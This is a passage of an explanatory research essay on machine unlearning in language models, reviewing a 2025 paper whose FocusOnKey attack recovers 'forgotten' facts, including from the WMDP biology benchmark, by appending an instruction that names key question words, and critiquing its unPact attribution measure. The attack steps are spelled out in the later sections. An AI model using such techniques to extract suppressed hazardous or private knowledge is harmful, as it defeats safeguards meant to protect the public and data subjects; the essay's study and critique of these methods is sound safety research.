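# Recovering "unlearned" knowledge by repeating key words in the prompt, and whether unlearning only reduces attention to them

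## What is unlearning, and how does a language model recall a fact?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a chosen part of its training data. There are several reasons to do this with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), points to European data protection law, which lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data, and to copyright suits such as the one the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Safety researchers also worry that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. Retraining the model without the unwanted data would work, but it costs too much to repeat for every request, so researchers look for cheaper ways to edit the existing model.

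Researchers disagree about whether those edits delete the information or only stop the model from producing it. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) argued that much of it remains. The team, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, recovered many "forgotten" answers by repeating certain words of the question in the prompt, an attack they named FocusOnKey. They concluded that unlearning mostly changes which words the model relies on. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what unlearning methods do to a model and roughly how a model recalls a fact.

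### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (In one of the Tsinghua team's examples, "nurses" becomes "n", "urs" and "es".) Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

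$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Such products get very small, so researchers take the logarithm. The log-probability is 0 for text that is certain and grows more negative as the text becomes less likely. It is about −0.7 for a probability of one half and about −4.6 for one in a hundred. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it computes with, to lower the loss, which is the log-probability of the training text with its sign flipped.

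A language model produces text by using a rule to pick tokens based on their probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. If a model gives a wrong song title a probability of 45 percent and the right one 40 percent, greedy decoding produces the wrong title every time, even though the right one is still almost as probable.

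### The retrained model as the standard

Call the data whose influence should go the forget set, and the data whose influence should stay the retain set. The standard for unlearning is the retrained model, trained from the start on the retain set alone. Ren and colleagues write the task as a search for the output distribution nearest to that model's:

$$p_u=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} D(p,p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ belongs to the retrained model, $\mathcal{P}$ holds the distributions that a given method can reach, and $D$ is some measure of distance.

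A model retrained without the forget set still scores above zero on questions about it. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used unlearning benchmark, scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. On questions about news articles, the original model scored 63.9 and the retrained model 33.1; on questions about the Harry Potter books, they scored 59.4 and 28.9. Presumably the retrained model earned some of its score by guessing and some from words that any sensible answer would share with the correct one. An unlearned model should match the retrained model's score, so a score of zero is too low. Similarly, an answer that an attack extracts counts as leftover knowledge only if the retrained model would not have produced it too.

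Experimenters rarely fully retrain a model. Lee and colleagues started from a base model that had never seen the material and fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a small dataset. They trained one copy on both sets and another on the retain set only, and used the second as the retrained model. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) makes a comparison closer to the definition, though with small models. It compares a one-billion-parameter model trained on web text plus the seven Harry Potter books with a model of the same size trained on the web text alone.

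### Four ways to unlearn

In the formulas below, $\theta$ stands for the weights being adjusted, $\theta_0$ for the weights before unlearning, $D_F$ and $D_R$ for the forget and retain sets, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards, lowering the log-probability of the forget set's text:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\right]$$

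The problem is that a log-probability has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a simple classifier that an example keeps changing the weights at full strength even after the model has stopped predicting it, so the weights keep drifting. In their language-model experiments, usefulness on other tasks soon fell to zero and the output became gibberish.

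**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) is their remedy. It takes a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers, drops the better answer, and treats the forget set as a list of worse ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],\qquad r=\frac{p(y\mid x;\theta)}{p(y\mid x;\theta_0)}$$

It makes the forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model, and its effect weakens as they become less likely. Differentiating the formula shows that its gradient equals that of gradient ascent times $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, a factor that is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as $r$ does. With $\beta=0.1$, which both Lee's team and the Tsinghua team used, the factor shrinks slowly and is still about two thirds once an answer has become a thousand times less likely.

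**Task vectors** involve no reversed training at all. One trains the model further on the forget set until it overfits, giving weights $\theta_{over}$, and then moves the original weights by the same amount in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_u=\theta_0-(\theta_{over}-\theta_0)$$

**Representation misdirection** (RMU) leaves the output probabilities aside and works on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes on the way from prompt to answer. Writing $M_\theta(t)$ for the hidden state at token $t$ in a chosen layer:

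$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{t\in D_F}\left\|M_\theta(t)-c\,u\right\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in D_R}\left\|M_\theta(t)-M_{\theta_0}(t)\right\|^2$$

The first part moves the hidden states of forget-set text towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, so that later layers cannot use them. The second part keeps the hidden states of other text close to their original values.

Gradient ascent and NPO have no such second part, and they need one. Most tokens in a forget set are ordinary language. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence about an author's birth year, in which "the author of" and "was born in" carry none of the information at issue, yet gradient ascent pushes on them as hard as on the rest. Experimenters therefore add one of two terms computed on the retain set, with a multiplier to set its strength. The simpler is the ordinary training loss, which keeps teaching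 the model the retain set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\left[-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\right]$$

The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which ties the model's predictions on retain-set text to those it made before:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid x;\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x;\theta_0)\right)\right]$$

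Lee and colleagues' results on news questions show how much these terms matter. A good method's results would be close to the retrained model's in both columns.

| Model | Score on forget-set questions | Score on retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + ordinary loss | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 50.2 | 44.8 |
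| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + ordinary loss | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 66.2 | 55.8 |

Without a retain term, even NPO ruined the model. With one, the model stayed more useful but, in three cases out of four, also kept much of what it should have forgotten. The task vector had almost no effect. These results depend on settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, so the methods could rank differently under other settings. Zhang, Qian and colleagues chose settings that made the model forget a lot while preserving its performance on the retain set. They tested six methods: the four combinations in the table, task vectors and RMU.

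### The test sets

Two of the Tsinghua team's three test sets, News and Books, come from MUSE. News consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, divided at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. Books uses the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and articles from a fan wiki as its retain set, so a method must remove the text of the novels but keep general knowledge of their world. In both, methods unlearn the text itself, and the model is then tested on questions that GPT-4 wrote from it. For example, one News article reports that Loreen won a song contest for Sweden with "Tattoo", and the model is asked to name the song. Researchers still use both sets with the same splits, as in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026).

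The third is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security without publishing anything truly dangerous. Experts wrote questions on topics that border on the hazardous ones or lead up to them. The same team developed RMU. The Tsinghua study used the biology part, which has 1,273 questions in the version described in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). Unlike the MUSE sets, WMDP uses questions with four choices, so a model with no relevant knowledge still gets about a quarter of them right. The knowledge it tests also comes from the model's original training rather than from a fine-tuning step that an experimenter can leave out, so most research groups cannot produce a true retrained model.

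*TOFU* (2024) avoids that last difficulty by using invented subject matter. GPT-4 generated biographies of 200 fictional authors and twenty question-answer pairs about each. The usual forget sets cover 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors, which is 40, 200 or 400 questions by the count in *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). Because these people can't appear in a model's earlier training data, experimenters control exactly what it has learned about them. The Tsinghua team did not use TOFU, but much other work on recovering unlearned answers does.

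### One question through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, its hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the hidden state at every position by adding the output of an attention part and the output of a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, the hidden state at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token.

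Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes attention weights, which determine how much information that position takes from each earlier one, and adds up the results. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel.

The feed-forward part treats each position by itself. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to view it as a memory made of pairs. Each pair has a key, which responds to some pattern in the input, and a value vector, which makes certain next tokens more likely. For a hidden state $x$, the output is

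$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

where $k_i$ are the keys, $v_i$ the value vectors, and $f$ a simple non-linear function. The coefficients $m_i$ depend on the input; the value vectors are fixed in the weights. In the 16-layer model they studied, people who looked at the texts that most excited a key could name a pattern for every one of the 160 keys in the sample. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The memory is not a card index, though. A typical input set off hundreds of pairs in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction matched that of none of its pairs. A fact can therefore be spread over many value vectors.

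Now take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", whose right continuation is "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced over a thousand such prompts through each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, by switching off parts of the computation and watching what happened to the answer. They arrived at the following sequence:

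1. In the early layers, the feed-forward parts load the hidden state at "Music", the last token of the subject, with all sorts of information about Beats Music. When the researchers cancelled the early feed-forward outputs at that position, the share of subject-related words they could read off the state fell by about 88 percent. Cancelling attention there cost less than 30 percent.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
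3. In later layers, attention at the last position draws on the loaded state at "Music" and pulls out the one attribute that the relation calls for. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in these layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent.

The division between attention layers that carry facts and feed-forward layers that store them is only approximate. For 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. The division also varies with architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in small Qwen models. Its methods did not fully agree. Restoring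 those attention outputs in a corrupted run brought the answer back, but severing them did little harm. Only a blunter intervention, setting them to zero, supported the first result. The standard picture is therefore safer for the two LLaMA models the Tsinghua team tested than for its Qwen model, Qwen3-14B, which is much larger than the Qwen models in this comparison.

With that picture in hand, one can ask where recall would break if an unlearned model no longer answered "Apple". Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set out three possibilities before testing them inside real models:

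- The model does not use the question words. Attention no longer brings "Beats Music" or "is owned by" to where the answer takes shape, so the later layers work from an incomplete question.
- The memory does not respond. The words arrive, but the coefficients on the relevant value vectors come out too small or otherwise wrong.
- The stored content is gone. The right pairs respond as before, but their value vectors no longer favour "Apple".

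A method could cause all three at once, each to some degree. But only the loss of stored content removes the fact from the weights. The other two leave it there, so a different prompt might still retrieve it.

### Suppression and erasure

Suppression means a model stops giving the information but still holds it in usable form. Erasure means nobody can extract the information from the model any better than from a retrained model. This definition of erasure doesn't refer to value vectors or any other part of the model, which is useful because facts may be stored in several places at once.

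Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or suppress it. They classify gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors as removal, because these methods try to undo the effect of training on the weights. They classify RMU as suppression. But Li and colleagues, who invented RMU, presented it, in a first version named CUT, as removing hazardous knowledge, and reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple classifiers trained on the hidden states could recover that knowledge. Ren and colleagues also conclude that gradient ascent and its relatives, despite aiming for removal, mostly suppress knowledge in practice.

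How much it matters whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed depends on who might try to recover it. Ren and colleagues suggest that a deletion request under data protection law may call for real removal, while for harmful knowledge it may be enough to control the output. The second claim is doubtful. Li and colleagues argued for unlearning because a model without the hazardous knowledge stays safe even after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. Suppression offers no such assurance, because the knowledge is still in the model and the right prompt could reach it. The usual test cannot distinguish suppression from removal, because it uses only one greedily decoded answer per question, and that answer would be wrong in either case.

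## Does an unlearned model stop relying on the key words of a question?

A wrong answer from an unlearned model is little evidence of what caused the error. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured which words of the question each answer depended on before and after unlearning. Their method, unPact, deletes one token of the prompt at a time and records how much less likely the answer becomes. If unlearning makes the model rely less on the words that used to lead it to the right answer, deleting those words should have less effect than it did before unlearning.

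Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied why chatbots give up correct answers when a user asks whether they are sure. They replaced single tokens with whitespace and measured how the answer's probability changed, a procedure they called PACT (prompt attribution and contribution tracking). UnPact, which is based on PACT, takes the same measurement on a model before and after unlearning.

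### Deleting one token at a time

The contribution of a prompt token $x_i$ to an answer $y$ is

$$C(x_i,y)=\mathrm{LP}(x,y)-\mathrm{LP}(x\setminus\{x_i\},y)$$

where LP is the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. A positive contribution means that the answer becomes less likely without the token, so the token supports it. A negative one means that the token works against it. A question of twenty tokens takes twenty-one measurements, one with the full prompt and one for each deletion.

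Most answers have several tokens, and here LP is an average over them:

$$\mathrm{LP}(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Dividing by the length $T$ keeps a long answer from looking improbable just because it is long, but it also makes the meaning of a contribution depend on the answer's length. A contribution of 0.69 means that deleting the token halves the probability of a one-token answer but makes a four-token answer sixteen times less likely. Averaging can also understate a token's effect. The answer to one of the News questions is the photographer Hugo Burnand. After "Hugo", the model may need little help from the question to predict "Burnand", so averaging over both names lowers the score of a question word that determines the first.

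In practice, unPact is only partly suited to closed models, although Zhang and colleagues say it can be used on them because it needs no access to a model's internals. In the self-correction study, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues had to limit their ChatGPT measurements to one-token yes-or-no answers, because OpenAI's interface did not let them fix the first part of an answer and get the probability of the rest. The unlearning study used only open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B.

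As an invented example, suppose the prompt "Who owns Beats Music?" has five tokens. The original model answers "Apple" with probability 0.60, and the unlearned model answers "Sony" with probability 0.40.

| Deleted token | Original model: probability of "Apple" | Contribution | Unlearned model: probability of "Sony" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.60 | | 0.40 | |
| Who | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
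| owns | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| Beats | 0.05 | 2.48 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Music | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ? | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.41 | −0.02 |

"Apple" depended mostly on "Beats" and "Music". "Sony" depends mostly on "owns".

### From contributions to key tokens

UnPact next picks out the key tokens, the ones with the largest positive contributions. If fewer than $\beta=24\%$ of the prompt's tokens have a positive contribution, all the tokens that do count as key. Otherwise, unPact normalises the positive contributions and keeps every token whose normalised value is above $\alpha=0.22$.

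In the example, four of the five tokens have positive contributions, so the second branch applies. The paper describes the normalising step only in general terms, and the key tokens for "Apple" depend on how it is done. Dividing by the sum of the positive contributions gives "Beats" 0.57, "Music" 0.25 and "owns" 0.16, so the key tokens are "Beats" and "Music". Dividing by the largest contribution instead gives "owns" 0.28, which makes it a key token too. For "Sony", the only key token is "owns" under either method.

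To compare two sets of key tokens, unPact turns each into a list of ones and zeros and takes the cosine between them. For sets $A$ and $B$ this comes down to

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

In the paper's own example, the key tokens are "Harry" and "Potter" before unlearning and only "Harry" after. The two sets share one token, so their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. This counts as a "correct focus" because it is above 0.5.

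With sets this small, a single token can decide the outcome. If the key tokens for "Apple" are "Beats" and "Music", the invented example scores 0 and fails. If they also include "owns", it scores $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, and passes. Two sets of two tokens that share one token score exactly 0.5 and fail. The cosine also doesn't measure how much each token contributes, so a token that barely clears the threshold counts as much as one that dominates the answer.

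Some of the key tokens look like noise. For a News question about a pay rise for nurses in Scotland, they include "What", "rise", "Scotland" and "n", the first piece of "nurses". Deleting "n" leaves a misspelt word, and part of the measured effect may come from the garbled prompt. For a question about an Israeli strike, the key tokens include "in" and "ards", the end of "Guards". *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), which also scores prompt tokens by their effect on an answer's log-probability, leaves out punctuation and formatting marks to reduce noise, but Zhang and colleagues describe no such filter.

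Deleting one word at a time also misses words that can substitute for each other. If either "Harry" or "Potter" alone is enough to identify the character, then deleting just one changes little, even though the answer depends on the name. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead removed random subsets of tokens, with each token removed with probability one half, and fitted scores to the results. This catches at least some of these cases because it sometimes removes both parts of a name together.

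### Retained and forgotten facts

The main experiment used questions about the forget-set material that the original model answered correctly. For each one, Zhang and colleagues found the key tokens behind the original model's correct answer and the key tokens behind whatever the unlearned model answered. They called a fact retained if the unlearned model still got it right and forgotten if it didn't. (A retained fact here is one that survived the attempt to remove it. It has nothing to do with the retain set.)

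GPT-4o-mini judged whether answers were right, because the usual word-overlap score was too literal. That score gave "100GB" a zero against the reference answer "100 gigabytes", and 37.5 percent of the correct answers scored below 20.

The figures below are the percentages of cases with a correct focus.

| Unlearning method | News, retained | News, forgotten | Books, retained | Books, forgotten | WMDP, retained | WMDP, forgotten |
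|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + ordinary loss | 56.2 | 31.9 | 38.1 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 64.5 | 26.7 | 66.7 | 27.5 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| NPO + ordinary loss | 81.1 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| NPO + KL | 74.4 | 45.5 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Task vector | 72.0 | 27.3 | 68.0 | 27.8 | 42.5 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 66.7 | 56.9 | 41.7 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 20.0 |
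| Average | 69.6 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 28.2 | 24.3 | 18.0 |

(The averages are the paper's. The six News figures for retained facts actually average 69.2, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The forgotten facts had the lower share in all eighteen comparisons. That consistency is the best evidence in the table, though the comparisons aren't independent, since they reuse the same questions and starting models. The size of the gap varies widely. On News, it is 57.1 points for NPO with the ordinary loss and 9.8 points for RMU. On WMDP, it is only 0.7 points for gradient ascent with the ordinary loss.

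Zhang and colleagues don't report the counts behind these percentages, and some look like fractions of small numbers. On Books, for instance, 41.7 percent could be 5 cases out of 12, and 38.1 percent could be 8 out of 21. If the samples were that small, one or two questions could account for a gap of six points.

The individual examples are in some ways more persuasive than the averages. When asked who chairs the Scottish junior doctors' committee of the British Medical Association, an unlearned model answered "28 July 2023". It gave another date when asked what condition the singer Lewis Capaldi has, and the depth and width of something in kilometres when asked for the deadline to apply for a voter certificate. A model that had used the question but lost the fact would more likely have named the wrong doctor or the wrong illness, so these answers suggest that the model was no longer using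 parts of the question. The paper also gives a question about the nurses' pay rise as an example of lost focus, but there the unlearned model answered 7 percent instead of the correct 6.5 percent, so it evidently recognised what kind of answer the question called for.

### How closely lost focus tracks forgetting

The model often loses focus on the key words for facts it retains and keeps it for facts it has forgotten. Both should be rare if loss of focus made the model forget. About three quarters of the retained WMDP answers fail the focus test even though they are correct, as do half of the retained Books answers. More than a third of the forgotten News facts pass the test, and with RMU more than half do.

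On News, 64.6 percent of forgotten facts have lost focus, compared with 30.4 percent of retained ones, so lost focus is about 2.1 times as common among forgotten facts. The ratio is 1.4 on Books and 1.08 on WMDP. On News, lost focus is therefore some evidence that a fact has been forgotten, but on WMDP it is almost none.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to news facts being recent, so the model probably learned them shallowly and relies more on the wording of the prompt. They also suggest that the fixed choices of a WMDP question constrain the answer and make its keywords less important. This is plausible, but guessing among the four choices would also shrink the WMDP gap. The better unlearning works, the more of the "retained" answers are lucky guesses, and the model should focus on the keywords no more when it guesses right than when it guesses wrong. The paper doesn't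 separate these explanations, so the WMDP columns are weak evidence both for and against the focus hypothesis.

RMU's result on News may have a different explanation. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that models unlearned with RMU become unreliable on general-knowledge questions that happen to contain tokens from the forget set. It compares unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in the prompt. If so, the model still relies on those words, but to produce its wrong answer. UnPact would still count them as key tokens, because deleting them would make the wrong answer less likely. This would fit the News result, where 56.9 percent of forgotten facts pass under RMU, better than the Books result, where only 25.0 percent do.

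### A wrong answer has its own key tokens

The comparison has a more basic problem, which is that UnPact computes key tokens for whatever answer the model gives. When a fact is retained, both sets of key tokens belong to the same answer, perhaps worded differently, but when it is forgotten, one set belongs to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. Different answers may well depend on different words, even within a single model that has not undergone unlearning. Some gap between the retained and forgotten columns would therefore appear regardless of how unlearning affected the model's use of the question.

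In the invented example, "Apple" might still be the unlearned model's second choice, with a probability of 0.30. This could fall to 0.28 without "Who", 0.17 without "owns", 0.03 without "Beats" and 0.10 without "Music", and stay the same without the question mark. The contributions to "Apple" would then be 0.07, 0.57, 2.30, 1.10 and 0, which give the same key tokens as in the original model with either way of normalising. The model would rely on the question for "Apple" just as it did before, and the only change would be that "Sony" is now more probable. Yet with the first way of normalising, unPact would report a complete loss of focus, because it measures only the contributions to "Sony".

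The focus table does not compare each token's contributions to the right and wrong answers. The obvious control is to compute how much each token contributes to the correct answer in the unlearned model, which requires no new method. One could also subtract each token's contribution to the wrong answer from its contribution to the right one. In the example, "Beats" contributes 2.25 more to "Apple" than to "Sony", while "owns" contributes 0.82 more to "Sony". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a similar method to analyse why models fail on benchmarks. It traces the difference between the scores of the wrong token and an alternative back through the layers to the input tokens.

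The earlier self-correction study offers some evidence that token contributions shift with wrong answers in ordinary models. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues compared cases in which a model kept its correct answer after "Are you sure?" with cases in which it abandoned it. The tokens of the original question tended to contribute more than the follow-up prompt when the model kept its answer, and less when it abandoned it. In one GPT-4o example where the model kept its answer, 10 of the question's 11 tokens had positive contributions, compared with 4 of 10 in an example where it did not. Since these models had not undergone unlearning, wrong answers in general can come with a different pattern of contributions, and only a comparison with ordinary mistakes would show how much of the difference is due to unlearning.

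The thresholds add to the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trying values between 0.1 and 0.5 and comparing how many key tokens stayed in focus for correct and for incorrect answers. They also set the cosine threshold by a search. They therefore tuned the test to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, then reported that it does so. They don't mention using a separate set of questions for the tuning. Tuning three thresholds could hardly produce a gap of 57 points, but it could easily widen a gap of six points, which is the average on WMDP.

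Finally, the retained and forgotten columns contain different questions. Facts that survive unlearning may differ from the rest, for example in having shorter answers or more distinctive names in the question, and this could also affect their focus scores. Even a clean correlation would not show whether the model forgets because its focus on the key words drops. The keyword attack is meant to test this by restoring the focus and checking whether the answer returns.

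### When the whole prompt stops mattering

Zhang and colleagues also used these measurements to explain catastrophic forgetting, in which an unlearned model loses abilities that no one meant to remove. This typically happens when training goes on too long or has no retain term. In the example they show, none of the prompt's tokens contributes to the output any more, and the model produces similar nonsense, such as a row of dots, whatever the question.

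Their explanation is that unlearning penalises every token alike. In the question "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", only "Samuel Paty" and "killed" relate to the target knowledge, while "when", "did" and "get" occur everywhere. Penalising them all equally also damages the model's use of common words, which it needs for everything else it does. Ren and colleagues' example of the author's birth year illustrates the same problem with gradient ascent. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) also attributes the problem to uniform updates. It proposes finding the output tokens whose predictions are most sensitive to the target knowledge and updating the model on those alone.

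UnPact's measurement adds little to this explanation. If a model produces the same output for every prompt, deleting a word can't change the output, so all contributions are zero by definition, whatever caused the collapse. The paper also doesn't show how making words less likely as output would lead a model to ignore them as input. On News and Books, gradient ascent and NPO train on running text and lower the probability of its tokens. The paper claims the model then ignores the same words in a question it never trained on. That may happen, but a low probability of writing "when" is different from a failure to use "when" in a question.

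Uniform penalties can't fully explain the collapse, since methods that share them collapse at different rates. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all act on every forget-set token, but NPO's penalty weakens, which slows the collapse. When Zhang and colleagues trained past the recommended number of passes and checked the models after each fifth of the training, NPO with the KL term drifted towards irrelevant and nonsensical answers, while RMU was less prone to this. The strength of a method's penalty and whether it ever stops seem to matter at least as much as which tokens it penalises.

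### Focus and attention weights

UnPact measures a model's "focus" by which deletions change its output probabilities, not by reading attention weights. Papers in this line of work tend to blur the distinction. Zhang and colleagues write of a model attending to key tokens, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, describes the assumption behind the keyword attack as "reduced attention to key tokens". If "attention" means the weights inside the transformer, the focus table doesn't establish that it is reduced.

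Attention weights are related to the effects of deleting words, but not closely enough to infer one from the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether attention could predict the effect of removing parts of a prompt. Averaging the weights over all heads did quite badly for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned a separate coefficient for each head, using 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each. This predicted the effects about as well as running many removals on every new example. So the weights contain information about which words matter, but only some heads are informative, and one has to find out which.

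The reason lies in what an attention layer adds up: a vector $v_j$ from each earlier token $j$, multiplied by its attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure a token's share of the layer's output $o_i$ at position $i$ as

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

A token can take most of the attention and still add almost nothing if its vector is short or points in an unrelated direction, as the first token of a text usually does. A measure that accounts for this was tested by ranking tokens in four ways, silencing the top-ranked ones in every layer, and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. Across four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. The improved measure still covers only the attention layers, while the effect of deleting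 a token also depends on everything after them.

A fall in a token's contribution could therefore result from any of the three failures that Hong and colleagues distinguished, including the loss of the stored content. If nothing in the model favours "Apple" any more, "Apple" is already unlikely, and deleting "Beats" can hardly make it less so. Distinguishing the three failures requires testing the model's internals, for example by copying attention states from one run into another.

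Even a model with the fact fully erased would probably fail the focus test. A retrained model that never learned who owns Beats Music would have to guess, and its guess would not necessarily depend on the words that led the original model to "Apple". MUSE includes retrained models for News and Books that could be used to check this, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. If those models lost focus about as often as the unlearned models do on forgotten facts, the table would be measuring lack of knowledge, whatever its cause.

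## How does the keyword attack work, and how much did it recover?

If an unlearned model gets a question wrong because it no longer relies on the key words, pointing it back to those words should restore the answer. FocusOnKey tries to do this by adding one sentence to the prompt. Other researchers had recovered unlearned content by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights. Zhang and colleagues object that this produces a new model, so it doesn't show what the unlearned model could still answer. They therefore changed only the prompt, and they used greedy decoding throughout.

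### Naming the key words again

The attack starts from a question that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model gets wrong. The attacker then does the following:

1. Run unPact on the original model to find the key tokens behind its correct answer.
2. Add the question word, such as "How" or "Which", to the list.
3. Choose some of the listed words and append a short instruction that names them, such as "Focus on … to answer" or "Your answer should focus on …".
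4. Give the longer prompt to the unlearned model, decode greedily, and let GPT-4o-mini compare the result with the reference answer.
5. Try other selections from the list.

The attack repeats key words once, in an instruction after the question. Because the words come from the question itself, the instruction adds no facts about the answer, but it does indicate which words matter. Zhang and colleagues expected this position to help because text near the end of a prompt often influences a model more.

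In the paper's main example, the unlearned model ignored the word "Northern" and answered wrongly. When "Your answer should focus on How, Northern" was added to the prompt, the model answered correctly, and "Northern" contributed to the answer both where it appeared in the added sentence and where it appeared in the original question.

Zhang and colleagues added the question word to the attack later, because it helped in preliminary experiments. One News question asks which three nuclear plants Germany took offline by a certain Saturday night, and its key tokens are "Germany" and "Saturday". The unlearned model answered "1, 2 and 3". Naming "Which" together with the two key tokens made the model rely on "Saturday" again and brought back the names of the plants. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models of this size respond weakly to question words. That is plausible, but the focus hypothesis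 doesn't easily explain why naming "Which" helped, since by unPact's measure the original model's answer didn't depend on that word. They don't report recovery rates with and without the question word, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from it.

Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many prompts they tried per question, and the number could be large. For the question about the Israeli strike, unPact finds four key tokens: "in", "Isra", "strike" and "ards". Adding "Which" makes five words, which have 31 non-empty subsets, or 62 prompts if each subset goes into both versions of the instruction. Going through the subsets is itself a series of trials, though Zhang and colleagues write that the attack works "even without exploring multiple trials". Their claim is true of any single prompt, since greedy decoding gives one answer.

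In the same example, the answer came back even though only some of the four key tokens regained their influence. The paper shows such changes of focus in a few examples but does not count them. Counting how often the answer or the focus returned without the other would have tested the hypothesis more directly than measuring the recovery rate, because an extra instruction might help for some other reason.

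The grading was lenient about extra material. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to judge answers by meaning and ignore irrelevant additions. It accepted one of the original model's answers that named Peter Murrell as the departing chief executive of the Scottish National Party, followed by two other people. An attack that prompts the model to list several candidates would get the same credit.

### Drawing many answers

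Zhang and colleagues compared FocusOnKey with a simpler attack, which leaves the question as it is and lets the model answer it repeatedly. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, introduced it as a criticism of greedy decoding. Instead of always taking the most probable token, the model picks each token at random according to its probability. If one such draw gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ draws does so is

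$$1-(1-p)^k$$

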